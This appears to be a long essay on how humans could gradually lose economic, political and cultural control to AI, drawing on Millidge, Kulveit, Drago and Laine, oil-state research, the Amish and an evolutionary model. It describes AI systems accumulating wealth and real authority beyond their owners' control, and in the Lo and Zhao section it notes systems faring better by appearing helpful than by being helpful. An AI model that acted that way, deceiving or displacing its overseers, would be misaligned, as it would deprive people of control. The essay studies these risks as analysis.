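Many people already get income or control from what they own rather than from their work. Shareholders choose the directors of companies they don't work for. A retired teacher lives on dividends from her pension fund and rent from a flat, although no employer needs her any more. Her neighbours could easily overpower her, but the courts and the police stop them from taking the flat. If the law kept protecting human property, all of humanity could retire on the income from its machines and decide what they produce.

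Obedient AI might give owners more power than they have today. In Aghion and Tirole's model, owners have little real authority over managers who know more than they do, but this does no harm if both sides want the same things. An AI manager that really tried to do what the owners wanted would come close to meeting that condition.

Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" extends the idea from one company to the whole world. It holds that humans can copy any strategy an AI system with its own aims could use to gain long-run influence, and do about as well with similar resources. If people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and such a system controls 1 per cent, people can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the system. If every group can copy the system's strategy, each should end up with as much influence as the system, so people together keep 99 per cent of the influence.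 They don't have to understand the strategy, but they need AI systems that are as capable as the rival and that try to help them. They can tell these systems to gather money and influence now and leave decisions about how to use that money and influence for later.

Humans could lose control even if they start out as owners. The wealth of people who spend it on themselves will grow more slowly than that of a system that reinvests everything. Some people will entrust their money to AI systems that don't serve them. People also need food and clean air, which machines don't, and a rival can threaten the supply of both.

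Even if the assumption holds, it protects humanity's share, not any particular person's. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and therefore earns the same rate of return. The distribution of wealth then stays roughly as it was when human work lost its value, and a family that had no savings at that point would have no way to earn any. The humans still in control would be those who already owned assets by then.

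### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and they could afford the large investments that the new industries needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best. This took a revolution in some countries but happened peacefully in many others.

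Millidge's explanation is partly that wealth changed form. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and owning most of the land did not bring ownership of them. Buying a little of everything wouldn't have solved this, because most of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet. Many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders could not buy a large stake. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they hold big listed companies and hardly any start-ups. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives the example of xAI, in which the Sultan of Oman could invest directly but an American saving for retirement could not.

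Landowners also lacked information. Suppose a field yields 10 units more than a tenant farmer needs to live on. The landlord knows this from experience and charges a rent of 10. A factory on the same field would earn 50 units above its other costs, but the landlord knows nothing about factories and asks for 15, so the industrialist keeps 35. If AI systems understood new industries better than human owners did, and could keep their own earnings, the owners would be in the landlord's position.

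Finally, Millidge argues that owners have little control over their companies even now. An investor with small stakes in a thousand firms has no reason to study any of them closely, and can usually do no more than stop the worst abuses. Some shareholders have less say than their stake suggests. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has held most of the votes with a minority of the shares. Millidge thinks owners could lose practical control long before they lost ownership if AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, in industries people didn't understand.

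One commenter on the forum version of the essay noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, since most families that lived off land in the eighteenth century no longer do. Even if every heir were rich, that would be evidence that they had benefited, but Millidge's claim is about power.

A better reply is that the aristocrats had no aligned machines. If they had owned 80 per cent of the capital, and 80 per cent of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept that share. This reply answers Millidge's point about information, because the experts on factories would then have worked for the landlords. But it holds only if owners can get aligned AI and know that they have it.

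The comparison is also limited because the aristocrats lost their position to other people. Their decline shows that one group of owners can displace another. For humans to lose ownership altogether, AI systems would have to hold wealth that they don't manage for any person.

### A share that leaks

If that did happen, even a small annual loss would add up. Millidge points out that owners keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all of the new value. Suppose humans own everything at first, and each year 1 per cent of their share passes to AI systems that act only for themselves. After *t* years the human share is 0.99^t. The table compares this with a slower and a faster rate of loss.

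| Share lost each year | Human share after 50 years | Human share after 100 years | Years until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 693 |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |

Human owners are likely to lose some wealth to AI agents through what economists call agency rent, the extra an agent can keep because its employer can't watch everything it does. Christiano, quoted in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, expects humans to lose power relative to AI as a result, much as China's rise makes Americans better off in absolute terms but reduces their relative power.

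Human owners could keep getting richer for a long time even as their share of wealth shrinks. If total wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and the leak is 1 per cent, they are about 71 times richer after 50 years, though their share has fallen to 61 per cent. A very small part of that wealth would keep everyone comfortable. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 per cent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The recipients would have no say in what happened to the other 99 per cent, or in whether anyone made such a gift again.

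The calculation's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate of loss. The loss might happen once and then stop, or it might speed up if AI systems invest better than people do.

A government could also return some of the wealth to people by taxing what AI systems own. With a tax of 4 per cent a year, the human share would fall only to 80 per cent. At that point, people lose 1 per cent of their 80 per cent each year and receive 4 per cent of the AI systems' 20 per cent. Both amounts equal 0.8 per cent of all wealth, so the share stops falling. In general, the share settles at the tax rate divided by the sum of the tax rate and the leak. Human ownership could therefore last indefinitely, but only if the state is able and willing to collect the tax.

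Most people may need the same help against wealthier people, even if no machine owns anything. Suppose small savers and large investors each own half of all wealth, and the savers earn 5 per cent a year while the investors earn 7. After 50 years the savers own 28 per cent. Trammell argues that wars and other shocks may no longer break up great fortunes if AI makes the world more stable. Unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Wealthy owners could vote down such a tax if votes were allotted by wealth. Whether it passes depends on voters who own very little, and on whether governments still have to listen to them.

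### Why governments have needed their citizens

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them. Kings needed taxes and soldiers to fight wars, and the people who supplied them could ask for something in return. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to modern states, which also need educated workers and citizens who mostly pay their taxes without being forced. On this view, which is the political side of implicit alignment, governments provided schools and widened voting rights partly in return for cooperation.

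AI could make governments less dependent on what their citizens can withhold. Suppose a government collects 60 units of tax from its citizens and 40 from companies. If half the citizens refuse to pay, it loses 30 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 940 units while citizens still pay 60, the same refusal costs it 3 per cent. Automating the police and the army would further reduce the government's dependence on its citizens.

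*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. Once AI brings in the money, spending on people no longer pays for itself. For example, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everybody an income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

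Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share elsewhere as oil does in these countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote, although hardly anybody needs their work. Votes can therefore bring benefits to people whose work is not needed. But pensioners live among workers, who pay for their pensions, have parents of their own and expect to grow old. No known democracy has yet had to support almost all its voters while depending on almost none of them.

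Giving everybody an income would keep people fed, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it would also give the state power over its citizens. Citizens who fund a government through taxes can threaten to stop paying. If the state instead used AI profits to replace lost wages, it could threaten to cut off people's income, and they would have to rely on it to remain loyal to its voters.

### What oil did to democracy

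Oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments can live on income that most citizens do nothing to produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He considered three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to lead to democracy, such as more education and skilled work. The first two would also apply to income from AI.

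Some of the reasoning was already disputed. As Ross reports, the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes had led people in the Middle East to demand representation. Harsh taxes caused revolts there, but the rebels did not press for democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the main finding. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, so comparing them may attribute to oil an effect that has another cause. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

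In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world. Then governments seized the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries producing over $500 of oil per person.

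This finding is the most useful one for the argument about AI because it suggests that the outcome depends on who receives the money. If AI companies kept their profits, as the oil companies once did, governments would still need taxes from their citizens, though the companies might gain a lot of influence over governments. If governments captured the profits, they would be in the same position as oil states after 1980. Countries without AI companies might receive neither the profits nor the taxes.

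Later research gives stronger support to the claim that oil helps authoritarian governments last than to the broader claim that it destroys democracy. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and found robust evidence for the first claim. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see substantial evidence for it, though they say scholars still don't agree whether there is a general curse. The effect on democracies is much less clear. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that it varies between countries, and according to Drago and Laine's summary, states that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the harm. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which recently made enormous discoveries.

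Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, and already had honest officials and a free press before anyone found oil there. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government can overcome the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway in time.

Norway's case shows that voters can keep control of a huge windfall if their institutions are strong before it arrives. It doesn't show that they could do so if nobody needed them, because Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait, and about 70 per cent of the state's revenue still comes from other sources.

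In dictatorships, people's fortunes have depended heavily on what their rulers feared. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis benefited greatly but did not gain control. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make threats of revolt much less credible.

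Oil also runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* compares countries before and after their production peaked and finds that the decline made governments more democratic. An autocrat living on AI income would face no such decline. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, so oil has probably been a milder test than AI would be. The research offers some hope to citizens of established democracies but very little to citizens of dictatorships.

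### An AI representative for everyone

People might make up for their lost leverage by using AI representatives, systems that each act for one person and in that person's interests. Suppose a housing company raises the rent in a block of 200 flats. A tenant's representative could read her lease, find that the increase breaks it, contact the other tenants' representatives and propose a joint refusal within minutes. It could also study the thousand companies in her pension fund and tell the fund how she wants to vote. Before an election, it could compare each candidate's past promises with their record. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of shareholders and voters, which is that they rarely have time to inform themselves.

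Jan Kulveit recommends such representatives but argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they aren't enough. He supposes that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's influence, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If only individuals got AI representatives, their share would rise, but it is hard to see why companies and states wouldn't get them too. If everyone gets them, those who can pay for more computing power will have better ones.

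Big companies can already afford better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap, because companies today rely on human brains, as their customers do. A customer can sometimes outwit a company whose best employee is no cleverer than she is, but she would have less chance using a cheap model against the most powerful one on the market. Companies also lose information and time when their employees coordinate, and AI systems built to work together could avoid much of this. AI systems representing individuals would find it harder to coordinate because their users want different things.

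Nobody knows how large these effects would be. Kulveit says his research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. In the housing example, a better model might let the company win every dispute, or might make no difference because the lease is clear.

One reader of his essay replied that representatives whose users share some values could coordinate far better than people do, so companies would not be the only ones to gain. Another asked why a company would do anything catastrophic for its own shareholders. That is a fair point about shareholders, but it doesn't help a tenant who owns no shares.

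The most developed reply was a proposal for a parliament of AI representatives. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI that the citizen could adjust to their own values, and these AIs would debate under fixed rules. The proposal would ban a free-for-all among private representatives because, as Kulveit argues, it would favour the rich and the reckless. The parliament would give the public as a whole much more control than private representatives could, since money would no longer buy a better advocate.

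But somebody would have to run the parliament's computers, keep the representatives equal and carry out what they decided. The proposal therefore needs a government that already serves its citizens, and Kulveit reaches the same conclusion. Representatives could help voters keep such a government honest, but they are less likely to create one where rulers don't want it. They would also pass on whatever their users had come to want, and Kulveit regards where those wants come from as a separate problem.

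### Companies that AI systems run

In most legal systems, an AI system can't own anything. Some laws also keep AI systems out of company boards. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human. These rules limit the leak Millidge describes, because whatever an AI system earns belongs by law to some person or company.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. When a swarm of AI agents causes harm, it may be impossible to tell which agents did it or whom they were working for, especially if some have since been deleted. To address this, every action an A-corp takes would need a digital certificate that leads investigators to the company and its human owner. The owner would give the certificate to an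 AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions on to other agents.

Property would also give the law a way to influence the agents. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it needs money and compute, so a company that might lose them in court has a reason to avoid causing harm. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share power only with agents that have the same goals, because any others might waste or steal the company's resources. A-corps that shared power more widely would go bankrupt, so in the long run each surviving A-corp would pursue one consistent set of goals.

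By Arbel and colleagues' own account, these would mostly be the AI managers' goals. The human owner would have formal authority but might have hardly any real authority. Suppose an A-corp earns 100 units a year, pays its owner 5 and lets its AI manager decide how to reinvest the other 95. The owner still owns the whole company, so nothing has leaked in Millidge's sense, but the AI decides how to use nearly all of the money. The owner's real authority would depend largely on whether they could withdraw the certificate at any time and would know when to do so.

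Millidge thinks humanity must deny AI systems this kind of independence and prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own costs. He would still let people use agents for limited tasks under human instructions. He sees little commercial reason to build fully independent agents, since owners would rather have machines whose profits they keep. Critics on the forum replied that companies will build them anyway, because an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more, just as an employee who can do so is.

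Denying AI systems property rights would be easier to enforce than banning capable agents, but an AI system could get around this rule by paying a person to hold shares on its behalf or by moving its business to a country with looser rules. The rule would also do nothing for people who own little. Humans would still own the property, but a few owners with obedient machines could hold nearly all of it.

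Some people think AI systems should have property for their own sake. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which humans and AI systems share power, and illustrates it with Millidge's comparison to the aristocracy. A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argued that many aristocrats benefited from industry and came to care more about other people's well-being than about their class's dominance. Another replied that whoever takes power is usually glad to have it, and asked whether AI systems would care about humans in return.

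This moral question may take a long time to settle, which is a reason not to grant AI systems property rights early. Legislators can grant them later if AI systems turn out to deserve them and people find a safe way to do it. Taking them back would be much harder, because companies run by AI might by then own a large share of the economy and could spend their wealth on lawyers and political campaigns. Voters who wanted to reverse the decision might have little to offer that anyone still needed.

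## Can one sphere stay under human control if the others do not?

People who had lost control of the economy might still hope to protect some part of life from it. For example, a democratic state could reserve jobs for humans, or a church could run its own farms and schools. Whether this would work depends on how spheres affect one another, the subject of the fifth of the six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

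We usually expect spheres to correct one another, as when governments fine companies that pollute rivers or newspapers expose corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Cultural movements have justified discriminatory laws, and governments have used their control of information to excuse seizing people's property.

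Repairing one sphere can also leave another more exposed. Suppose a government bans AI companions that manipulate lonely people. Officials then have to decide what counts as manipulation, and they could use that power against their critics. Citizens might demand more referendums to check the officials, but policy would then depend more on what voters believe, which AI may already be shaping. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human control starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, which researchers still dispute.

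Spheres can weaken one another without all collapsing. Whether they collapse depends on how strongly each sphere affects the next. Suppose AI companies get 1 per cent of job protections repealed, and the extra profit pays for lobbying that removes another 0.5 per cent. If each later round is also half as large as the one before, the total loss is only 2 per cent. If each round is instead nine-tenths as large, the loss is 10 per cent. All the protections eventually disappear only if each round is at least 99 per cent as large as the one before.

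### From AI profits to weaker job protection

Recent American politics offers some evidence. AI companies make money for their executives and investors, some of whom give part of it to super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from people who run or invest in OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

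Companies also lobby directly. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat proposed overriding state AI laws for three years in June 2026. These events don't prove that the trip influenced the draft.

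Weaker rules can then affect jobs. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have limited the use of AI in firing workers. Governors elsewhere also blocked broad AI bills they thought would burden the industry too much (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Where employers can replace people more easily, AI companies sell more and have more to spend on politics. Workers who lose their jobs stop paying the union dues that helped finance the companies' political opponents.

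The economist Luigi Zingales has described this kind of loop in general terms. As *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises his argument, a firm that dominates its market is better able to gain political influence and has more reason to want it.

In the November 2026 elections, however, the money achieved less than its donors had hoped. Super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losers. The main crypto network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks' largest general-election bet also failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

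Earlier in the year, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill, lost a primary for Congress. The two leading AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. One of them, Public First, favours regulation, so his defeat can't simply be attributed to the industry's money. White attributes much of the super PACs' leverage to lawmakers' fear of them, so election results may understate what such money achieves, although the super PACs' losses should reduce that fear.

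In late November, after the elections, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither the president nor a federal agency could cancel state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### When a state protects the other spheres

A state that people still control can also extend human control to other spheres. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a new version of the bill he had vetoed. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) explains that employers may no longer rely solely on AI to fire or discipline anyone. If they rely on it primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or peer reviews. This gives the reviewer something to check the AI's result against, which the doctors at Cigna lacked.

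Newsom signed other bills the same day, including limits on AI in patient care, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). If the laws work, union members keep their jobs for longer and go on paying dues, and unions can press for further protection. The state then helps keep people in the economy, which in turn helps keep the state responsive. But a rule about dismissals won't stop an employer from leaving a job empty when someone retires.

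*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) doubts that such rescues can succeed, because the institutions meant to correct the others decline at the same time. California is a counterexample for now, since its workers still have jobs, unions and votes that matter to politicians. The objection would be stronger if workers later lost most of this leverage. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends taxing AI's output before governments lose their reason to look after citizens.

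Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. Countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits may also become weaker than countries that don't, and the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least influence. A state that protects human work resembles a small community inside a larger society, except that no higher authority defends it against its rivals.

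### How the Amish decide on a telephone

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, have limited their use of technology for more than a century, but they ban few devices completely. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that each church district, a congregation of a few dozen households at most, makes its own rules.

Twice a year, before communion, members review the *Ordnung*, their mostly unwritten code of conduct. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda and can delay a change. Between reviews, people try new practices. The district may gradually accept one, or it may tell members to stop after months or years.

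The Amish care more about whether a device makes people too independent of one another than about whether it saves time. Many are allowed to hire a driver but not to own a car, because someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on others. The rules are strictest in schools and homes and looser on distant building sites.

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Amish builders began using mobile phones in the 1990s, but many Amish people became alarmed when phones gained internet access. Some districts have since had members exchange their mobile phones for a wireless box that carries calls but not texts, video or data.

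These districts have meaningful control over their use of telephones. They set an aim, see how a device affects their community and can reverse a decision. They can also watch how it affects their neighbours first. This works best when the effects are visible. One Amish businessman told young people that no one can consistently make good choices alone, and that a smartphone hides each person's choices from everyone else. A private AI adviser would create the same problem.

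The Amish population has also grown quickly. It reached 421,200 in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017, and doubles about every 20 years, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Few outsiders join, but families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. Each couple therefore raises about 4.25 members of the next generation. If couples had only two children and the same share joined, that number would fall to 1.7, and the community would shrink by 15 per cent each generation unless it attracted converts.

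### What the Amish depend on

The Amish can make rules for themselves partly because outsiders let them. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the military draft, social security and attending school until age sixteen. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, and a committee of outsiders organised their defence. Ten years later, the court refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying social security taxes for his workers. Amish pacifists also rely on police and armed forces they don't serve in.

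The growing Amish population needs land or other work. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly, they say, to find reasonably priced farmland and governments that suit their way of life. They now have to compete with data centres for some of that land. AgriNews' *Balancing act* (2026) describes an $11 billion Amazon data centre on 1,200 acres in northern Indiana, a region with large Amish settlements. A company with that budget can outbid almost any farmer. If Amazon had paid $100,000 an acre, far more than a farmer could recover by growing crops, the land would have cost $120 million, or about 1 per cent of the project.

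Data centres still occupy a tiny part of America's roughly 880 million acres of farmland, so they put pressure on it only locally. But *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could eventually make land and energy too expensive for people, even if other goods become cheap. Farmers have started to resist. The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau wants a temporary halt to data-centre construction while the effects on farmland are studied (Partsch, 2026, *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau calls for data center moratorium*), but it has to persuade the government to impose one.

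### Lively cultures with little outside influence

Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present state of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists combine traditional and contemporary methods, digital media spread cultural knowledge, and tribes are in closer contact. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they have little influence in the states around them. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI produced and selected most of what people saw.

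The history of these peoples shows that a community with a rich culture can still lose its land, and even its children, when it lacks outside protection. Under an 1887 American law, the government divided tribal land into private plots and sold much of what remained. Tribal holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Government boarding schools also separated children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages.

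The comparison with AI is imperfect. Settlers wanted the land for themselves, whereas obedient AI systems would take it only if their owners wanted them to. But Indigenous peoples have won back some rights by appealing to human judges and voters, and that would be harder if machines or a few owners controlled the state.

### Does evolution favour independence?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a model from evolutionary biology to examine whether people who can manage without AI would become more or less common. Staying independent costs them a fraction *c* of their offspring in normal times. With probability *p* in each human generation, AI fails so badly that only independent people have offspring. If a share *f* of a family line stays independent, the line's long-run growth rate is

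p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf).

This is highest when *f* equals *p* ÷ *c*, or 1 if *p* is greater than *c*. Independence works like insurance, so selection favours more of it when failures are common and less when independence is expensive.

Independent people are also the ones who can judge AI systems and restrict the copying of those that don't help humans. In a numerical example, an AI system that helps humans has 20 per cent fewer copies as a result, so helpful systems spread faster only if the penalty for not helping exceeds 20 per cent. People could impose a penalty of 50 per cent if everyone were independent, and this maximum falls in proportion to the independent share. Control therefore requires more than 40 per cent of people to stay independent. The table uses these figures and assumes that independent people have 30 per cent fewer offspring as a result of their independence.

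| Chance of an AI failure per human generation | Independent share that selection favours | Penalty people can impose | Enough for control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 5% | No |
| 9% | 30% | 15% | No |
| 15% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 30% | 100% | 50% | Yes |

As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people stay independent, and humans can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Rare failures can still sustain enough independence if many generations of AI systems pass within one human generation. It takes 13 AI generations if each has a 1 per cent chance of failure, and 64 if the chance is 0.2 per cent.

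Harsh penalties don't always help. In another example, where people misjudge a tenth of AI systems, penalties work only if they are between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, systems do better by appearing helpful than by being helpful.

Lo and Zhao also simulate human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. Humans can help AI systems recover from failures, but the systems can also recover partly by themselves. In 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened, humans came out ahead in 52 per cent. In one pair of runs, five early failures held AI back long enough for humans to grow, while a single early failure did not. If AI can't recover at all without human help, it can't drive humans to extinction in this model, because human decline also weakens AI.

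All these thresholds depend on invented values, and Lo and Zhao warn against treating them as forecasts. The model also assumes that independent people have fewer children. The Amish have far more children than their neighbours, so selection could favour a group like them even if AI never failed. But if the Amish population kept doubling every 20 years and the rest of the United States and Canada stayed at about 380 million people, the Amish would need roughly 185 years to reach 40 per cent of the total. Even then, the model's conclusion might not follow, because being able to farm without AI doesn't enable anyone to evaluate or restrict it.

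### What a protected sphere needs

The Amish and Indigenous examples suggest that a sphere needs four things to stay under human control when the society around it does not.

| Need | What members can do | What depends on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable land and energy | Keep land they own, share costs and use less | The price of additional land, taxes, and access to water and power |
| Legal standing | Vote, find allies and go to court | Whether lawmakers and judges grant exemptions and uphold them |
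| Defence | Keep order among themselves | Whether police and armed forces protect them |
| New members | Raise and teach children, and welcome converts | Whether the law lets them teach, and what else young people can choose |

Members have the most influence over recruitment, though most communities can't count on families having five children each to supply new members. A village nursery that wants to keep AI out, for example, has to persuade young adults to train for work that machines might do more cheaply. Members can partly secure land and energy by buying early and living modestly, but a growing community will have to buy more of both at whatever price others are willing to pay.

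They can do much less about legal standing and defence. Owning a farm or a nursery building is worth little if the state can seize it, tax it beyond the owners' means or let someone else take it. A sphere can therefore survive in an economy people no longer control if the state still protects it. If people also lose control of the state, the sphere depends on the tolerance of whoever or whatever governs.

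That tolerance is easier to get when other people give up little by granting it. Amish exemptions hardly affect other Americans, because the Amish are about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada and their land is mostly useful for farming. Other people would give up more by leaving the Amish alone if there were millions of them, or if machines could earn a hundred times as much from the same fields.
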